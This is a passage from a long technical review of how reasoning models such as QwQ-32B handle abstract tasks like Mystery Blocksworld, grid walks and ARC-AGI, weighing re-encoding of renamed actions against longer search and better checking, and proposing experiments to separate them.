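Shuffling the sentences changed 2.5 percent of GPT-5.4's answers in mathematics, 27 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's and 84 percent of o4-mini's. These tests used 133 to 500 problems, depending on the model and task. A separate control compared attention to real and shuffled traces in three open-weight models, with only 50 examples per task. The difference was 3 to 19 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 6 for the small Qwen3-0.6B. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1's attention depends more on the content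 of its trace than Qwen3-0.6B's does, but the comparison does not measure accuracy. The 7-point cut-off for calling attention "semantic" came from the same data. An accompanying analysis of where in the network the answer forms used just 15 problems and one small model.

### A definition and its echo

Suppose that QwQ-32B writes "attack = pick up" early in a trace. If the model uses that line directly when it plans, the note explains the gain, and any change it causes in the encoding of "attack" is only a side effect. Even if the model never translates the word, the prompt contains a similar line, because it lists what every action requires and changes.

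The random-string naming is the best natural example of a model using a written note. QwQ-32B translated the strings in writing and did better on this version than on any other disguised version Kharlapenko and colleagues tested. It also finished well before the point where encodings level off for the other namings. So once the model has a good translation, it doesn't need slow refinement over 7,000 tokens to succeed.

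This doesn't rule out re-encoding, because the translation could change the encoding of "tltezi" immediately. The model could also have planned with "pick up" and converted the moves back at the end, so that the encoding of "tltezi" hardly mattered. We don't know which happened, because the researchers excluded this naming from their analysis of hidden states. Measuring the encoding just before and just after the written translation would show whether it changes abruptly.

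The steering experiments offer some evidence that the encodings do more than echo the written notes. Altering the encodings while the notes stayed readable shouldn't affect accuracy if they were only an echo, yet subtracting them reduced accuracy more than the control did. The effects are small, though, and the model tolerated a single vector for all the action words, as expected if it can look up the rules.

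### Separating the note from the encoding

To separate the two, an experimenter has to remove each while keeping the other. The starting point would be a trace of about 7,000 tokens, in which the encodings have settled. The experimenter marks every sentence that states what an action does, including the rules in the prompt, and saves the hidden states of the action words. The model then continues under one of four conditions:

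| Definitions | Encodings of action words | Result if the model consults the note directly | Result if the note works through the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Normal | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy |
| Blocked | Kept | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Readable | Reset to their state at 2,000 tokens | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Blocked | Reset | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

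Blocking means preventing all later tokens from attending to the marked sentences. The cache preserves the encodings already computed from those sentences, whereas deleting the sentences and rerunning the text would remove the encodings too. Once the definitions are blocked, the saved states contain information that is no longer available from the text the model can attend to. The experimenter would insert the saved action-specific component at each new mention of "attack", since the model could no longer build it from the definitions.

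Information can still leak when the definitions are blocked. The hidden states of words that follow a definition may already contain part of it, and a worked example such as "attack A, so now pain A" reveals much of the rule without stating it. If accuracy holds after blocking, the model may be relying on these sources rather than on the encoding of "attack". A further condition should therefore block the definitions and swap the action words' encodings with each other. If accuracy then collapses, the model was relying on those encodings. The experiment also needs a run that blocks an equal number of sentences that define nothing, because blocking attention could itself harm the model's performance.

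Another version would change the definition instead of hiding it. After 7,000 tokens, the experimenter would swap the descriptions of "attack" and "succumb" but leave the cached states of the earlier action words unchanged. The model is relying on the rewritten text if its next moves follow the new roles, and on what it has already encoded if they follow the old ones. The experimenter could score each move without waiting for a complete plan, so each trace would supply many observations.

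For the version that measures solved puzzles, the existing set of 14 namings with about 100 puzzles each would be large enough to show a five-point fall in accuracy clearly, but not a two-point fall. At 25 percent accuracy, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if the runs were independent.

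## Could longer search or better checking explain the gain?

QwQ-32B may solve more puzzles than other models because it tries more plans and catches more mistakes, regardless of how its encoding of "attack" changes. Search means trying partial plans and abandoning those that don't work. Checking means testing a single move or a whole plan against the rules and the goal. Search needs some checking, since a solver has to notice that a plan has failed before it can abandon it.

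### Search and checking in the traces

In the traces that Kharlapenko and colleagues read, the model compares the start with the goal, searches for moves, and then builds and checks a plan. In the six-move example, the model would find that C craves A at the start, while the goal requires A to crave C.

The model searches in two directions. Working backwards, it looks for a move that produces a fact in the goal. For example, "overcome Block B from Block A" makes B crave A, but it requires "pain" to be true of B and "province" to be true of A, so the model next looks for moves that make those facts true. Working forwards, it tries an action such as "attack Block B" to see which states it can reach. This search takes up roughly the first half of the trace. In the second half, the model rebuilds its draft plans whenever conflicts arise.

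These descriptions don't show how much search or checking contributes. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report how often each activity appears or whether solved puzzles involve more of it than failed ones.

### How much is there to search?

The search space of a four-block puzzle is small enough to count by hand. To arrange n blocks in k stacks, line them up in one of n! orders and cut the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. The position of a stack on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!:

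number of arrangements = (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts.

| Stacks on the table | Four blocks on the table, hand empty | Three blocks on the table, one in the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | – |
| Total | 73 | 13 |

Any of the four blocks can be in the hand, so the last column represents 4 × 13 = 52 states. Adding the other 73 gives a total of 125.

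Legal moves are just as easy to count. With an empty hand and k stacks, the solver can lift the top block of any stack, which gives k moves. With a block in the hand, it can put the block on the table or on any of the k stacks, which gives k + 1. The 125 states have 272 moves in total. A trace of 16,000 tokens has room for about 59 tokens per move, so the model could in principle write out every legal move in the puzzle.

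A solver that doesn't detect repeated states has much more to search. Each state has about 2.2 legal moves on average, so a typical starting point leads to more than 11,000 sequences of 12 moves.

But a solver that understands the actions in Blocksworld doesn't need to search. It can take every stack apart by unstacking and putting down at most three blocks, then build the goal from the bottom up by picking up and stacking at most three. This takes at most 12 moves, and the checking program accepts any valid plan, however long. Any legal move can also be undone with another, so a bad choice only makes the plan longer unless the move is illegal, which makes the whole plan invalid.

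### Identical structure, different scores

Renaming leaves the search space the same size, yet QwQ-32B's accuracy falls from 96 percent with ordinary names to between 5 and 48 percent when other words replace them. The size of the search space therefore can't explain the drop.

The model also has room to search when it does badly. It solved 65 percent of the puzzles with random-string names but only about a third of those with the "attack" naming, where its traces were about eight times as long. This suggests that the model writes longer traces when it finds a puzzle hard, and that the extra length doesn't guarantee a solution.

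The argument is limited because how much of the space a model explores depends on the knowledge it can apply. With ordinary action names, QwQ-32B can use familiar advice, such as clearing a block before moving it, and skip most of the 125 states. When the actions are called "attack" and "feast", it may not apply this advice. The search then becomes longer only because the model hasn't yet identified what the actions do.

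Bad names could also cause rule errors during search or checking. Suppose a plan has m moves and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others and without any checking. Then the whole plan is valid with probability qᵐ. For six-move plans, 96 percent accuracy requires a q of 99.3 percent, 48 percent accuracy requires a q of 88 percent, and 5 percent accuracy requires a q of 61 percent. Getting one move in nine wrong instead of one in 150 would therefore halve the model's score.

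The argument also doesn't apply to the gap between models. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct get the same puzzles in the same words, and one may simply search further or check more carefully.

### Does searching in one long trace pay off?

Some of the best evidence that search habits matter comes from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on this game. Both played poorly at first, but after training Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama 30 percent.

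The researchers trace the difference to four habits: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the goal). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training began. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers. Examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer output alone wasn't enough.

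These habits closely resemble what QwQ-32B does in the block puzzle. But the experiment shows what a model needs to benefit from reinforcement learning, not how much search contributes to a finished model's answers. Written habits are also an imperfect measure of what a model does. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another without writing whether each one worked.

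A model can search with less computation by making many short, separate attempts instead of writing one long trace. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods under equal amounts of computation. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. One kind of model learned from complete records of depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before returning to the last choice. The other learned only from correct solutions and could make several attempts at each problem.

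Separate attempts worked better on Countdown, while a single long search worked better on Sudoku. On Countdown, the model trained on search records copied the depth-first program's search patterns, including inefficient ones, while the model that made separate attempts solved most problems in fewer than ten. The search model also wrote out steps it could have done silently. When the researchers removed one step from each search in its training data, it performed as well as the other model.

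The comparison favours separate attempts in one respect, because it counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which amounts to giving the model a perfect checker. Reinforcement learning then improved the search models consistently, while the other models got better at single attempts but gained less from making many attempts. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, so the results from before that stage may understate what it gains from a long search.

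A similar comparison is possible for Mystery Blocksworld with figures already published. QwQ-32B's average trace is as long as about 11 attempts by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Like the base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could have a success rate of up to about 1 percent per attempt despite its score of zero. Eleven independent attempts would then solve at most

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10 percent

of the puzzles, even with a perfect checker to pick out the correct plan. QwQ-32B solved 35 percent with one. Giving the ordinary model the same number of tokens to spend on separate attempts would therefore leave most of the gap. Either QwQ-32B's training makes each of its attempts much better, or its later attempts benefit from what it wrote during the earlier ones.

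### Choosing which branch to follow

A solver can also search better without searching longer, by choosing more promising branches. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information that would help it choose them in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. They stopped Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, at uncertain points in 500 mathematics solutions and listed every next token the model gave a probability of at least 1 percent. For each token, they let the model finish the solution 128 times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

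The estimated success rates of the best and worst tokens at a given point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Much of that difference may be noise. If the true success rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 128 runs has a standard error of 4.4 points. Among five equally good tokens, the highest estimate would then exceed the lowest by about 10 points on average. At true success rates of 10 or 90 percent, the average gap would be about 6 points.

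The probes are better evidence, because chance differences can't help a probe on problems it hasn't seen. Linear probes on the hidden state at each candidate token ranked the candidates better than the model's own probabilities did. When the researchers used the probes to choose tokens during generation, the model solved more problems. So the model has some information about which branch is better but doesn't fully use it when choosing tokens normally.

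In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues reach a compatible result at a coarser scale. They describe a trace as a path through six kinds of reasoning state, which they can detect in the model's hidden states. They report that the pattern of transitions between these states helps distinguish successful traces from failing ones. Steering the model at the ends of sentences towards more useful transitions improved its performance on four benchmarks.

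A model can search for an answer without writing the search down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason by updating their hidden states over many steps without writing anything. In 32 percent of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. In 72 percent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. QwQ-32B would have to make a similar switch with "attack", where the first association is also misleading.

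Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases where the model switched answers, and the study concludes that revising its answer makes the model more accurate. The comparison doesn't establish this, since the questions on which the model switches may differ from the rest. The new answer was correct in 52 percent of switches, so many switches replaced one wrong answer with another or a correct answer with a wrong one.

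High accuracy doesn't require extensive visible search either. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models of 2026. Of these, GPT-6 Astra had the shortest and least branching traces, and its accuracy was at or near the top.

### How checking could raise accuracy

Good checking can make up for poor planning. Suppose a model's drafts are valid with probability v, and it catches an invalid draft with probability c, always accepts a valid one, and writes a fresh draft whenever it rejects the last. If it has enough room to continue until it accepts a plan, its accuracy is

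v / (v + (1 − v)(1 − c))

If v is 25 percent, accuracy is 25 percent when the model catches no errors, 40 percent when it catches half, and 77 percent when it catches nine in ten. Better checking alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between QwQ-32B and the distilled Qwen model.

The formula assumes that the check is equally likely to catch any error. If the model drafts a plan using the wrong requirements for "attack", it may check the plan against those same requirements. It would then catch almost none of the resulting errors, however often it checked.

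### A mechanism for checking

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that check its attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with reinforcement learning until its traces always followed the same pattern. The model tried one combination after another and labelled each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number.

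Just before the label, a linear probe could distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones with more than 90 percent accuracy in nearly all layers. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could make the model label a wrong combination correct. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model had reached it. With these heads switched off, the model almost always failed to recognise a correct solution and kept searching. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect.

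This is better evidence than most probing studies offer because it identifies components the model needs for its verdict. But the mechanism isn't specific to reasoning models. Given five worked examples, the base model could play the game in the same format, and switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checking too. The three heads mattered less in the base model, which Lee and colleagues take to suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened and concentrated an existing mechanism. In a distilled 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt checking, and even then the model usually recovered: it called a correct answer wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself.

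The mechanism might carry over to only one of the two kinds of checking in Mystery Blocksworld. In Countdown, the model compares a number it has just calculated with a number in the prompt. Testing whether a finished arrangement matches the goal is a similar comparison, since the prompt lists the goal facts. Testing whether a move is legal is harder because the model has to identify which facts "attack" requires and determine whether they are true at that point in the plan. This check therefore depends on the model's understanding of the action.

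### Right and wrong answers in hidden states

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the search for correctness signals to larger models, including QwQ-32B. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to mark the answer reached in each part as right or wrong. They trained probes to predict this mark from the part's last hidden state.

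The probes did well on mathematics and less well on logic. For the distilled Llama-8B model, they scored 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.63 on KnowLogic. The block puzzle has more in common with the logic questions, so probes that are reliable on mathematics may not be reliable on the puzzle.

The hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be correct before the model gives it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way through a part of the trace and peaked at 79 percent near the end. The model doesn't act on all of this information. Stopping the trace as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 24 percent of the tokens without losing accuracy.

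They found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long traces, and suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens self-checking. But each model processed its own output, so the reasoning model's hidden states followed a long trace and the ordinary model's followed a short answer. The difference could come from the text instead of the weights. Running the ordinary model over the reasoning model's traces would separate these explanations, as it did for the encodings of "attack".

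### Most reflection changes nothing

A model can be good at detecting whether its answer is right and still rarely correct a wrong one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point at which a trace reached a possible answer, and human raters agreed with 94 percent of a sample of its identifications. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

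More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged. Most models turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 2 percent of reflections. Reflection used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Those percentages slightly understate how much reflection helps, because a correct first answer leaves nothing to correct. The share of errors removed is a fairer measure. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7 percent with full traces and 80.9 percent when a detector stopped each trace at the first answer. Continuing therefore removed about one in five errors, though detector mistakes may account for some of the difference. In smaller models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on long traces, a wrong answer was followed by a correct one only about 4 to 6 percent of the time.

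The gains from training came almost entirely from better first answers. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model's first answers by 4.6 points, and reflection added another 0.3. Fine-tuning on traces with six answers instead of one improved accuracy by about 4 points, only 0.3 of which came from reflection. Including more examples of successful correction in the training data made no difference. Reflection in the training data therefore seems to help models get the answer right the first time.

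This is evidence against late checking as the main source of the reasoning models' advantage, at least in mathematics. It isn't evidence against checking in general, because this definition of reflection excludes checking that a model does before its first answer, such as noticing an arithmetic slip. In Mystery Blocksworld, QwQ-32B uses thousands of tokens to explore and rebuild before it has a complete plan, and any checking it does during that time would improve its first plan.

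The block puzzle would allow a cleaner version of the study. A researcher could extract the first complete plan from each of QwQ-32B's traces, run it through the program that scores the final plans, and compare the first plans' accuracy with that of the final plans. If about 35 percent of the first plans were already correct with the "attack" naming, the final verification would account for almost none of the model's success.

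### When every trace has the same length

Longer search and better checking are alternatives to better representations as explanations of the gain only if they work equally well however the model encodes the actions. That is plausible for some steps, such as keeping a list of the plans already tried, but less so for choosing the next move or judging whether a move is legal, since both depend on how the model interprets an action such as "attack".

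Search could also improve the model's encodings. When the model tries "attack Block B" and writes down the consequences, it can use that new text to better encode what "attack" does. Failed plans would then be useful even though they don't appear in the answer.

Holding the length of the trace constant separates these possibilities to some extent:

| Explanation, taken by itself | Prediction at equal length |
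|---|---|
| Longer search | QwQ-32B does equally well with every naming, and its lead over other models disappears |
| Better checking | First plans are equally good, and the difference appears only after the model has checked and revised them |
| Better representations | Illegal moves are more common in the harder namings and become rarer later in the trace |

The published scores are evidence that longer traces don't explain the whole gain. Llama Nemotron's traces were similar in length to those of both distilled models, but it solved about twice as many mystery puzzles as either. A model might still search more efficiently within the same number of tokens, so similar length doesn't rule out search as an explanation.

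Testing the third prediction requires a record of errors, which Kharlapenko and colleagues don't provide. A program could follow the moves in QwQ-32B's trace and sort its mistakes into misapplied rules, errors about where the blocks are, and legal plans that miss the goal. If the gardening words hurt performance because the model can't ignore their usual meanings, misapplied rules should account for most of the extra failures. If all three kinds of error increase together, the words may be disrupting the model's reasoning more generally.

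A stricter test would compare one 16,000-token trace with eleven fresh traces of about 1,500 tokens each, all by QwQ-32B, and use the plan-checking program to pick out any correct plan. The weights would be the same and the total length about the same, but the short traces would have the advantage of a perfect checker. If the long trace still solved more puzzles, the model must build up something during it that is lost with each restart. That could be written notes, a record of failed plans, or a better encoding of the actions. Adding encodings from late in a long trace to the short traces would then show how much of the difference they can make up without the notes.

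## Does the account hold on other abstract tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one puzzle. If re-encoding is a general reason why reasoning models do well on abstract tasks, it should also matter in other abstract tasks. The closest test uses a task from Park and colleagues, in which a model reads a sequence of words generated by a walk on a hidden grid. Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model that has formed the grid in its hidden states can use it for anything besides continuing the walk.

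### A few tokens of delay

They tested four open-weight models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI. All four are instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models. The words lay on a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, or along a line of 16 or 25 positions.

To check that a layout had formed, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy and a second measure, the distance correlation. If word i sits at position (x(i), y(i)), this is the correlation, over all pairs of words, between

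‖h(i) − h(j)‖ and |x(i) − x(j)| + |y(i) − y(j)|

The correlation is between the distance separating two words' average hidden states and the number of steps between the words on the grid. The layouts generally became clearer as the text grew longer, but in OLMo the 16-word line appeared early and later collapsed. Lepori and colleagues therefore used the text length at which the correlation peaked for each model and layout.

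In the first experiment, the models only had to name a valid next word. In one condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to write an answer marker before the next word. The models were reliable in the first condition but struggled in the second, even though only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer. The layout was about equally clear in both conditions, and longer walks of 1,500 steps didn't help.

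Lepori and colleagues conclude that the layouts are largely inert. The copying circuits that Arditi described suggest a slightly different interpretation. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and looks up what followed it. After the delay, the current token is a marker, so the model first has to find the last word of the walk. It may fail at that extra step, and its success without a delay may never have depended on the layout. One could test this by asking the model to repeat the last word of the walk after the same delay.

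### Two steps down

The second experiment is harder to pass by copying. Suppose part of the grid looks like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| city | ink | toy |
| air | baby | zoo |
| wing | cat | jam |

After the walk, the model sees examples such as "ink" leading to "cat" and "toy" leading to "jam", and has to give the word that "city" leads to. The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "wing". "City" and "wing" are never next to each other in the walk, so looking up what followed "city" gives a wrong answer. The researchers also tried "one step down" and, on the larger grid, a rule that moves two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten examples.

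All four models did poorly. Their best scores, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40 percent for both the one-step and the two-step rule. With the one-step rule, picking one of the query word's neighbours at random would score 33 percent on this grid and 53 percent on the 16-word line.

A model might score 33 percent on the two-step task without knowing anything about the grid, although the result looks more impressive because the answer is never a neighbour. Only eight pairs of words on this grid fit the rule, and the prompt contained six of them. If the six were all different, they used up 12 of the 16 words, and the query used another, so the model could guess among the remaining three.

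The models did much better when the prompt listed every word with its coordinates. Some exceeded 75 percent on the four-by-four grid with both rules, so they could infer a rule like "two steps down" from examples. The comparison is imperfect because coordinates also show which way is down. A walk looks the same if the grid is rotated or mirrored, so a model given a walk instead has to work out the direction from the examples.

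Lepori and colleagues also examined the hidden states of the words in the examples, where the model has to apply the rule. The layout was less clear there than in the walk. They take this as further evidence that the model isn't using what it encoded. Strictly, though, an inert representation is present but unused, and this one was partly missing where the model needed it.

Arditi proposes that the layout forms because attention mixes each word's neighbours into its hidden state, which would explain the loss. In the examples, "ink" follows the label "Input" and a colon, so there is no neighbour to mix in. The layout would then depend on the walk around a word and would not persist when the word appears in a new setting. A new encoding of "attack" that behaved this way would be of little use to a planner, because the model explores an action in one kind of sentence and uses it in another.

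The models might also have failed to relate the examples to the walk. To test this, the researchers put three complete rounds of walk and examples before the query, all with the same words in the same places, but accuracy remained poor.

### Better on lines, worse on grids

Lepori and colleagues gave the same tasks to four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The walks had 1,500 steps. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, a limit that had made little difference in early trials.

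| Task | Open-weight models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Name a valid next word | Reliable without a delay, poor with one | Good, except Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Apply a rule on a line | Poor | Partial success for some models |
| Apply a rule on a grid | Poor, about 40 percent at best | Collapse |
| Apply a rule on a grid with coordinates given | Above 75 percent for some models | At ceiling (Gemini only) |
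| Say what the layout is | Not tested | Good but imperfect (Gemini only) |

The reasoning models were especially good at naming next words on grids, but then failed to apply a rule on that layout. Knowing each word's neighbours is evidently not enough to apply the rule. A model can easily rebuild a line by joining pairs of neighbours end to end, then count along it. To rebuild a five-by-five grid, it has to fit 25 words and 40 links together in two dimensions.

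In the last task, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark all the answers, including its own, and accept any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the answer put every word in the wrong place. A high score therefore shows that Gemini identified the kind of structure, but not that it had a usable map. Stating the grid's size in the prompt and explaining that the examples link one position to another improved the Gemini models' accuracy on the rules but didn't make it perfect.

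Reducing the reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't let users switch reasoning off, so the researchers cut it to 128 tokens, which often made the model worse at both naming next words and applying rules. Flash can answer without reasoning, and doing so often improved its accuracy greatly, most clearly for next words on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states and did better than with its faulty written reasoning. They couldn't check this without access to the models' hidden states. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

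### Using the encoding or going round it

Where reasoning helps, it could do so in two ways. The trace might make an inert layout usable, so that "city" carries its position wherever the word appears. Or the model might leave the layout unused, write the structure down, for example as a list of rows, and read the answer off the list. Lepori and colleagues call written reasoning an "alternative pathway" but say they don't understand how it relates to the hidden states.

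The results with coordinates support the written route. Gemma and OLMo improved greatly when the structure was stated in words, even without a reasoning trace. A reasoning model that writes out a list of coordinates gets much the same help. However, reading the list also changes hidden states, so a word that the model has just placed in row 1, column 2 may get a new encoding. Researchers could test this in an open-weight reasoning model by measuring the layout among the example words before and after the model writes out the grid. If the written list restored the layout among those words, the two routes would be parts of one process.

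Mystery Blocksworld is more like the version of the grid task with coordinates than the version without them, because its prompt states what every action requires and changes, whereas a random walk never states the structure of the grid. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still solves none of the puzzles, so its difficulty can't be only that the structure is unstated. The failures on the grid are therefore weaker evidence about how the model handles a renamed action like "attack" than we might expect from two tasks that both give words new meanings.

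### Abstracting from names in one pass

A different line of work suggests that models can sometimes ignore names without any long trace. In the experiments of Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the model sees two short patterns and has to finish a third:

cat dog cat / sun map sun / pen cup ?

In the examples, the first and third words match (a pattern known as ABA), so the word that completes "pen cup" is "pen". If the examples were "dog cat cat" and "map sun sun" (ABB), the answer would be "cup". The researchers drew the words at random, so associations between them couldn't help. Llama3-70B got 95 percent right without writing any reasoning.

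Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work in turn:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third word of each pattern attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where the match was, first or second, and mostly leave out which word it was. "Cat" and "sun" both come to stand for A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each finished pattern and predict that an A comes next.
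3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is A in the unfinished pattern and raise the probability of "pen".

To test the first two steps, the researchers patched hidden activity from one prompt into another:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat dog cat / sun map sun / pen cup | ABA | pen |
| dog cat cat / map sun sun / cup pen | ABB | pen |

The answer is "pen" in both prompts. If the patched heads carried a word from the second prompt into the first, the model should still score "pen" higher. If they carried the role B, it should switch to "cup", which is wrong for both prompts. The researchers measured how much the patch raised the score of "cup" relative to "pen". Suppose the model originally gives "pen" a score of 10 and "cup" 6, and after the patch gives them 7 and 9. The score of "cup" minus that of "pen" rises from −4 to 2, so the effect is 6.

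A fairly small set of heads produced this shift, in the layers and at the positions that the proposal predicts. A second test, which kept the rule fixed and swapped the two words of the unfinished pattern, identified the retrieval heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost no heads were left. But the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter, so removing random heads would have been a harder comparison. The patching and removal tests each used only 20 prompts.

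Most of the symbolic induction heads are not the heads that copy repeated text. Scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13 across heads, which makes it less likely that the result is just ordinary copying.

However, the abstraction wasn't complete, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models' reasoning depends on content as well as form. QwQ-32B's accuracy varied widely between namings, which would fit that suggestion.

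These results are evidence against the claim that abstraction always requires thousands of tokens of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about Blocksworld, because the abstraction they involve is much simpler. The model can tell whether two words match from a three-word pattern, and the role lasts only until that pattern ends. In the mystery puzzles, the role of "attack" depends on several facts about a block before and after the move, and the model has to keep that role fixed through a long plan. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later member of the same family, solved 2 percent of these puzzles even when Kharlapenko and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, so a mechanism for matching and labelling words is evidently not enough for planning with them.

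### When training rewards ignoring names

If ordinary models can have such mechanisms, the training data may determine whether they develop them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the same kind of pattern. To test for abstract roles, they averaged the hidden state at the third word over many ABA prompts (e_A) and over many ABB prompts (e_B). In an ABA prompt, they then changed the hidden state z at that word, in every layer at once:

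z′ = z − e_A + e_B

The "flip rate" is the share of prompts for which this edit makes the model give the answer that the other rule would require.

| What Li and Webb varied | Least diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
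| Number of rules (100-word vocabulary) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always have the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row is the most relevant to misleading names. When every word always played the same role in training, the models could answer from the word alone. They scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but the edit hardly ever changed their answers. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed.

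Reversed roles resemble the naming in which "release" means picking up a block and "grasp" means putting it down. QwQ-32B solved 7 percent of the puzzles with that naming. Ordinary text ties these verbs to their usual roles almost as firmly as Li and Webb's most biased training data tied each word to A or B. Reasoning training might help by rewarding a model for following definitions rather than habits. This is a conjecture, because Li and Webb trained no reasoning models and their patterns contain no definitions.

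The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed transformer features that seem useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 percent or higher. Even networks without attention showed signs of the same abstraction. When Li and Webb kept training small-vocabulary models long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Two models with the same score, or one model at two stages of training, can therefore differ in whether they use an abstract role.

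The edit also provides a more specific test than the shuffled vectors in the steering experiments on QwQ-32B. Replacing one role with another should produce one particular wrong answer, whereas shuffling should only lower accuracy. In Mystery Blocksworld, researchers could swap the encodings of "attack" and "succumb" and check whether the model's next moves follow the swapped rules.

### ARC-AGI

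The best-known tests of abstract reasoning in AI are the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no misleading names, but they also come without stated rules, so the solver has to find the structure from examples, as with the hidden grid of words.

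The best entry in the 2025 competition run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks, scored 24 percent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, identifies the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and improves it. Some loops adjust a network's weights for each puzzle, and networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining achieved competitive scores this way. Success at ARC-AGI therefore doesn't require re-encoding in context, since a system can change its weights instead.

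ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game works and what its goal is, and then plan. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games it solves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported scores of 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent under the same general kind of test and 99.9 percent under another.

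The difference between Astra's two scores lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at six settings of reasoning effort:

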